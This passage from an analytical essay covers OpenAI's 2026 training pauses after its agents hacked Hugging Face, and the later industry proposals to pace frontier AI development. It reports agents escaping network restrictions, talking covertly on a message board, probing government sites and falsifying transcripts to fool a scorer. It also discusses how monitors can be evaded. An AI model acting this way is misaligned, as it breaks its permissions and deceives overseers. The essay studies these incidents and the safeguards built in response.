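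Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". But OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. In the meantime, the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended.

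TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began. The announcement of 18 August describes the two weeks in the past tense, which suggests that they had ended by then and so had begun by 4 August.

The second pause began in late September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later decision to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system further to look for other gaps.

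Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that OpenAI's decision to pause came hours after the company said on 25 September that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Despite this timing, OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the breach of 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same cause.

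OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, about four weeks after the pause began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. This second pause was longer than the summer's two-week halt and seems to have covered more of the work on the top models, although the breach that led to it was much less serious.

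### Whether the Preparedness Framework triggered the pauses

OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's Critical rating for cyberattacks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that rating. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On that account, the company appears to have paused because of a written rule.

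The dates fit that account poorly. OpenAI restricted its research immediately after the incident, and the halt in reinforcement learning had probably begun by 4 August. OpenAI didn't conclude that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra until 7 August, more than two weeks after the first restrictions. It may have had suspicions about Astra earlier, but it hadn't made the judgement the framework calls for. In its 26 August report, OpenAI also listed delaying frontier training among its responses to the incident.

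Astra was not involved in the attack, and neither OpenAI nor METR says the pause resulted from a rating of the research model that was involved. OpenAI had already imposed the first restrictions by 28 July, when it said it would take the matter to the framework's Safety Advisory Group after finishing its review.

Most likely, OpenAI began the pause because of an accident, and its framework then added requirements for Astra and probably prolonged the slowdown. The company also seems to have seen the framework's limits, since it wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework.

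In September the reasoning was closer to an if-then commitment. OpenAI had a safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped training when an agent reached the internet, because the first assumption was then false. The quoted explanation doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, but the framework requires adequate safeguards while OpenAI is still developing a Critical model, and such a safety case is a sensible way to apply that requirement.

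### Safeguards before and after the harm

OpenAI already used other AI models to monitor agents' written chain of thought, a safeguard that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This monitoring covered many frontier training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under its new procedures, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If everyone had followed those procedures in July, the tests would have stopped most of a day before the break-in.

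Adopting the monitoring after the attack does not help Hugging Face, though it may protect other companies. This matters for the compatibility claim because a developer that adds a safeguard after an accident has to deal with the accident as well as implement the safeguard, and the accident also harms others.

There are reasons to doubt OpenAI's estimate. It describes the monitoring in use by late August, which OpenAI had improved with hindsight during the investigation. The July version might have done worse. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* also cites OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, although they were trying to fool the scorer.

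An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the people who dealt with it treated it as a security problem, and their leaders didn't know what the agents' communication meant. Another missed opportunity came during training, which may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some of them scored better for it.

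OpenAI had handled another problem that summer more promptly. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, describes a model for long tasks, which a limited number of staff had been using. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write better tests. Altman had hoped gradual release would allow this kind of correction. It worked here because the people watching the model had the authority to stop it, or quickly reached someone who did.

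### What the pauses cost OpenAI

In July OpenAI wrote that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In August it reported significant costs and delays to frontier research, but gave no figures for either. It had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes the cost of delayed research.

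The only specific figure OpenAI gave for continuing overhead is roughly 20% extra computing power for monitoring. If a company has a fixed supply of chips and they are the only limit on its speed, work that would have taken ten weeks takes twelve. The real slowdown should be smaller, because training also uses computing power for other things and researchers need time to think between experiments.

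The pauses had little visible effect on customers. When Altman announced the first pause, he wrote, "We still expect to ship great new models soon", and said that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after that announcement, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 25 days after the second pause ended. SecureBio had received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for testing only three days after training resumed, so OpenAI had probably done most of the model's training before the pause.

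The pauses made OpenAI train its models later than it otherwise would have. Most of the delay affects models that OpenAI hasn't announced, so a comparison of release dates would miss it. Outsiders may never learn when those models would have come out without the pauses.

### Other possible motives

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), and OpenAI had just admitted that its models had hacked another company. A pause could reassure investors and lawmakers. On 14 August, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, but by 2 September it had paused some training too (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). This could be a race to the top or two companies competing to look responsible,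 though Anthropic also had rogue agents of its own to deal with.

TechSpot wondered how much a threat by Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI, and reproduced his 10 August post. The post came too late to explain the start of the pause, which had probably begun by 4 August, but political pressure may have affected how OpenAI presented the pause.

A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggested that OpenAI wanted an excuse for disappointing finances. A related suspicion is that the company was short of computing power and paused training to free up chips for paying customers. Neither idea fits the details very well. OpenAI committed a large amount of additional computing power to monitoring, which would be an unlikely choice if it were trying to save chips. It also kept its next products on course, so the pause wouldn't have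 excused weak sales that summer. Either motive could still have made the decision easier.

Altman replied that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety and alignment. In an interview quoted by eWeek, he said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Any company in OpenAI's position would make such statements of intent, so the events are better evidence. OpenAI had just learned that its agents had taken over part of its own research network, and it would have needed to stop some work regardless of any concern for its reputation.

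OpenAI's concern for its reputation may better explain how it described the pause. It told reporters that the two weeks were evidence that it was "pacing model development". Stopping work after a break-in is ordinary incident response, and even a company with no interest in AI safety would have done some of it. Holding back the largest training run to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour goes further, and is closer to what advocates of pacing mean.

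### Whether earlier safeguards would have saved time

The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models* observed that stronger monitoring, alignment or security might each have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI might have avoided the delay by spending more on safety in the spring.

In hindsight, OpenAI would probably have saved time by extending its monitoring earlier, based on a rough estimate from its own figures. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If OpenAI had monitored all the relevant training and testing from that day, the 20% of extra computing would have delayed its work by at most two weeks. Because of the accident, it lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models, faced further delay to the largest run, and had to use staff time for the investigation and repairs. OpenAI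 had to adopt the monitoring anyway, so starting earlier would have added only ten weeks of the extra computing.

But OpenAI didn't know in May that there would be an accident. By the formula given earlier, waiting saves time on average when (p − q) × H is greater than d. If the safeguards add two weeks (d) and an accident causes a four-week delay (H), the safeguards have to reduce the chance of an accident by more than 50 percentage points. If the delay is ten weeks, the reduction has to be more than 20 points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the largest run was on hold, so H could be four weeks, ten weeks or some other length.

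Some of the delay might also have happened without the accident. OpenAI would still have found in August that Astra might be Critical, and would have needed stronger security for it. Earlier monitoring would not have prevented that part of the delay, but earlier work on isolating the models might have reduced it, since the same controls protect against both dangers.

A quick repair in May probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, either. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked one route that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected system and restarted its tests. By the time it finished rebuilding on 8 July, agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have needed something closer to the slow, resource-intensive work it did in August, or monitoring that led someone to stop the tests.

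OpenAI spent much of the summer strengthening its research systems, but in September an agent still got through and reached a chatbot. The earlier work may have kept the breach small, but OpenAI paused a second time, for about four weeks. In early July, it had resumed testing within days of an outage that its agents caused. The September response was much more cautious, and it slowed development. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so better safeguards may for a while lead to more stops, each after a less harmful event.

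## The calls to slow down in late 2026

OpenAI's pauses slowed only one company, but in the same months Altman and Amodei began asking the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November each published a proposal for how to do it. This differs from their original position, since someone who thinks careful companies can also move fast has no obvious reason to ask everyone to slow down.

### From testing models to pacing them

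In June, Amodei's proposals were still about releases. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outsiders test them and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Until then he had supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a law written too early might miss them. He allowed that the most powerful systems might one day need stricter treatment, more like nuclear material than aircraft, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." His proposed testing rules did not limit how fast a company could improve its models.

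In late July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. The government was already holding up releases by other means, with few published rules about when it would do so. It had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

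Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement, and Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Anthropic's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cited the company's own research on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

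By 12 September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

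The second reason is a forecast that nobody can check yet, but there is outside evidence for the first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Still, Amodei's description of what was happening inside Anthropic seems broadly right.

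### Why Amodei thought slowing made little sense in 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month stop. Amodei still thinks this was a bad idea at the time, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training can go wrong, so an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

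This is a fairly convincing argument about alignment research. Investigators studying the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face learned things they could not have learned from GPT-4. If a developer can delay for only one year, it will probably learn more by doing so once its models can misbehave in ways worth studying.

But the pause letter also called for shared safety protocols and outside auditors, which depend less on having a capable model to study. A company could have let auditors work in its offices in 2023, or secured its network against theft, whatever its models could do. Amodei himself complained in June 2026 that policy was at least a year behind the technology. He would presumably answer, as he did about early legislation, that rules written in 2023 would have targeted the wrong risks. That is a good reason not to have fixed the details of a biological weapons test then,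 but a weaker reason not to have built the institutions that companies and governments were now trying to build in a hurry.

His argument also depends on someone noticing when the extra time has become worth having. Amodei noticed this in the summer of 2026, partly because of an accident at a rival company.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei wrote that if developers paced themselves together, they could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This is a new form of the compatibility claim, whose demanding version was that safeguards take little time. Amodei now grants that they take a good deal of time, but holds that a company can keep its position if its rivals lose the same amount.

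The new claim is easier to defend, but it is narrower. If every company takes an extra year, their ranking may stay the same, but patients wait a year longer for whatever AI would have done for them. Amodei writes in the same essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He argues that the risk justifies the wait, which means accepting a trade-off between safety and rapid progress.

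Altman's position moved in the same direction. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported the company's change of tone on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, writes that Altman responded to the calls for pacing by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. He also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands and insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Later that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards among countries. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that companies need common rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying that their September pause came "at a real competitive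 cost". If that is true, it counts against the idea that a company can be careful alone and lose little.

All this depends on the companies being able and willing to agree. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which rivals hold back their products. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 November, the day before both posts, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. A rival may be hard to recruit if it is already benefiting from the process the others want to restrain.

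Each company also has to be able to check that the others are keeping to the deal. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who have the same kind of access as employees and report whether the company does what it promised. METR's work on acceleration at Anthropic was a small trial of this. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that might speed up other developers. Evidence that would convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down would often also help the rival go faster, so the companies would have to rely largely on the evaluators' word.

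China is the hardest problem for a slowdown. David Sacks, the investor who opposes an AI regulator, predicted in August that China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Suppose he is right, and American companies are nine months ahead. If they slowed to half speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, the Chinese companies would draw level after 18 months. The Americans would make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain nine extra months for safety work, the same as their lead. The gain would be the same at any reduced speed, so a country that slows down alone can gain at most as much time as its lead before it falls behind.

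Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Getting that much extra time would therefore require China to slow down as well, or the lead to grow. He wants to pursue both, through talks with China and export controls on chips. He welcomes the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting incidents, though it falls far short of a limit that each side can verify.

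The arithmetic is a little too pessimistic, because Chinese developers train partly on the answers of American models and would lose some speed if those models improved more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a delay of a few weeks or months.

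### A limit on ability or a limit on speed

The proposals of November differ in what they would limit, and the difference decides whether the leading company keeps its lead.

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" on how capable a model may become. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He would measure capability partly by perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which they also call the loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that new transformative abilities will appear when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7. Pachocki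 didn't know which abilities, and he expected the current ways of auditing alignment to work less well by then.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking it.

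On the same day, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training or using a new frontier model, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two principles are pacing frontier development in general and setting a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without restraint. For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next.

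Suppose two companies must stop at the same capability limit until a monitoring milestone is met. If the leader reaches the limit in March, its rival reaches it in June, and the milestone is met in September, both resume from the same place and the leader loses its three-month lead. A fixed wait after each new model delays both companies equally and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. Only the fixed wait is consistent with Amodei's assurance that pacing preserves commercial advantage.

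But a fixed 90-day wait ends even if nobody has learned anything. Pachocki's limit would hold until the safety work was done, which is closer to an if-then commitment and to what the signatories of the pause letter wanted.

His limit also needs a measure that works across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, but one company counts it as one token and the other as two, the second company's model has half the loss per token and appears much closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character of the same text would fix that. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, doesn't affect the loss, so a developer could stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable that way.

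Anthropic replied constructively, this time following OpenAI's example. On 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a full system of pacing would have to make up for.

### What Anthropic did without waiting for the others

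Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by then. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Some launches had slipped, but customers kept the models they already had.

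Whenever Anthropic trains a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as an experiment and a small first step towards the legal speed limit.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. They come from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) and include several of the most senior people, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The reassignment may matter more than the delay, because 100 people would do 100 person-years of work in a year, compared with less than 12 in six weeks.

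Anthropic's written framework doesn't seem to have required the delay, the 14-day wait or the transfers. Amodei calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral". By then Anthropic had declared that it met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and Cotra (2026) had reached the same view from METR's evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. But under the policy, meeting the threshold leads to a delay only if no competitor is close, or if every competitor at that level can show that it has contained the risk. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the first condition very unlikely to be met, and nobody has offered evidence that the second is met.

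The pause in releases comes closest to being required by a written rule, because the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining its protections against biological weapons. If those protections had fallen short on a new model, the company would have had to hold the model back. But the policy doesn't cover hacking by customers, so delaying a release to improve the filters against hacking would be the company's own choice.

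These safeguards bind in the sense used here, since without them Anthropic would have started training in November and released some models sooner. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a training run on its own because its security and alignment weren't yet good enough. So the withdrawn rule wasn't necessary for a pause of this kind. It is unclear whether the company would do the same for six months with a rival about to overtake it.

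### How much progress the delays give up

In a paragraph on the delay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. One way to check this is to look at how much models normally improve in six weeks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an evaluation for METR, measured time horizons on tasks that mostly involve software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If progress stopped completely for t days, the time horizon at the end would be smaller than it would otherwise have been by a factor of

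2^(t / 110)

Six weeks is about 0.4 of a doubling time, so on this trend time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.3. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, which would rise to about 35 hours in that time.

| Delay | Part of a doubling | Factor lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's wait | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Six weeks, Anthropic's pretraining delay | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 days, lower figure proposed for law | 0.55 | 1.5 |
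| 90 days, upper figure proposed for law | 0.8 | 1.8 |

These are upper bounds, because progress continues while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic can give its existing models more reinforcement learning, run experiments on the idle chips and keep looking for better training methods. When the run starts in January, it will use whatever the researchers have learned since November, and should produce a somewhat better model than the November run would have.

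The 14-day wait slows research even less than the table suggests, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take just under 12 days with the new one, so they lose just over two days. A 90-day wait would lose them 15. If the new model would double their speed, the 14-day wait loses them seven days. The rule therefore holds a company back most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is when unrestrained self-improvement would be most dangerous. This counts in the design's favour, even if two weeks is very short.

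A single delay also does not change the rate of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months both before and after the delay, Anthropic reaches each level six weeks later than it otherwise would have. To make doublings take 7.2 months, it would need to add 3.6 months of delay to every doubling. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, it would need nine to seventeen six-week delays. The proposed legal waiting period is more like pacing in this respect, because it would apply to every new frontier model.

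However, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's data that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it falls by 0.018 in six weeks, which would have taken nearly ten months at the older rate. If Anthropic's models are improving in the same way, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back as much progress as a much longer pause would have two years earlier. Six weeks without better safeguards would then also be more dangerous than they used to be.

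That comparison may overstate the benefit of the delay. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of the sevenfold figure. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, it benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catch-up and won't last. The explanation fits the timing of OpenAI's releases reasonably well, but it concerns only OpenAI, so it doesn't affect METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

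### Whether the delays are real, and who should set the pace

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. This is hard for outsiders to rule out, since only Anthropic knows its original schedule. Others replied that moving so many researchers off capabilities work would be a large sacrifice to make for a fake pause, and that an employee would probably expose one. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, and embedded evaluators could in principle settle the question by checking the company's plans from October.

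Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may expect the delay to cost little, or they may value a reputation for care, but one morning's trading isn't enough to show which. The same report noted that Anthropic's 14-day delay is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to impose on everyone. The obvious defence is that a company can wait longer if its rivals must wait too. That defence repeats the new form of the compatibility claim, and it implies that the voluntary wait is about as long as Anthropic thinks it can bear alone.

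A more basic complaint is that "pacing" has no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause, which he thinks would leave developers in a worse position when they resumed. But he argues that until someone specifies how pacing would work, its supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver, and its opponents can attack proposals nobody has made. The posts of 30 November, twelve days later, partly addressed this. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is specific enough to debate, but the proposed limit on perplexity is not yet, because it has no number.

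In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the people making the proposals. He grants that Amodei is probably sincere, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked for it to slow, and that he wasn't worried enough to put off selling shares to the public. (Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.) Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes that prediction plausible.

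Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill, and who earn perhaps a fifth of what the employees around them do, will end up applying for jobs there. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

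The record so far is better than this prediction. METR published its judgement that Anthropic's main argument about misalignment was far from adequate, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Karpf's point concerns serious conflicts between the company's interests and the evaluators' findings. In such a conflict, it would matter that Anthropic could redact METR's evidence and that no law guarantees METR's access.

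Amodei's second essay partly agrees with him. Mowshowitz quotes its position that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. This goes further than self-regulation and further than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in October, which would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on both points, but he doubts their premise that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Mowshowitz is right, a 90-day wait is too short no matter how many companies observe it.
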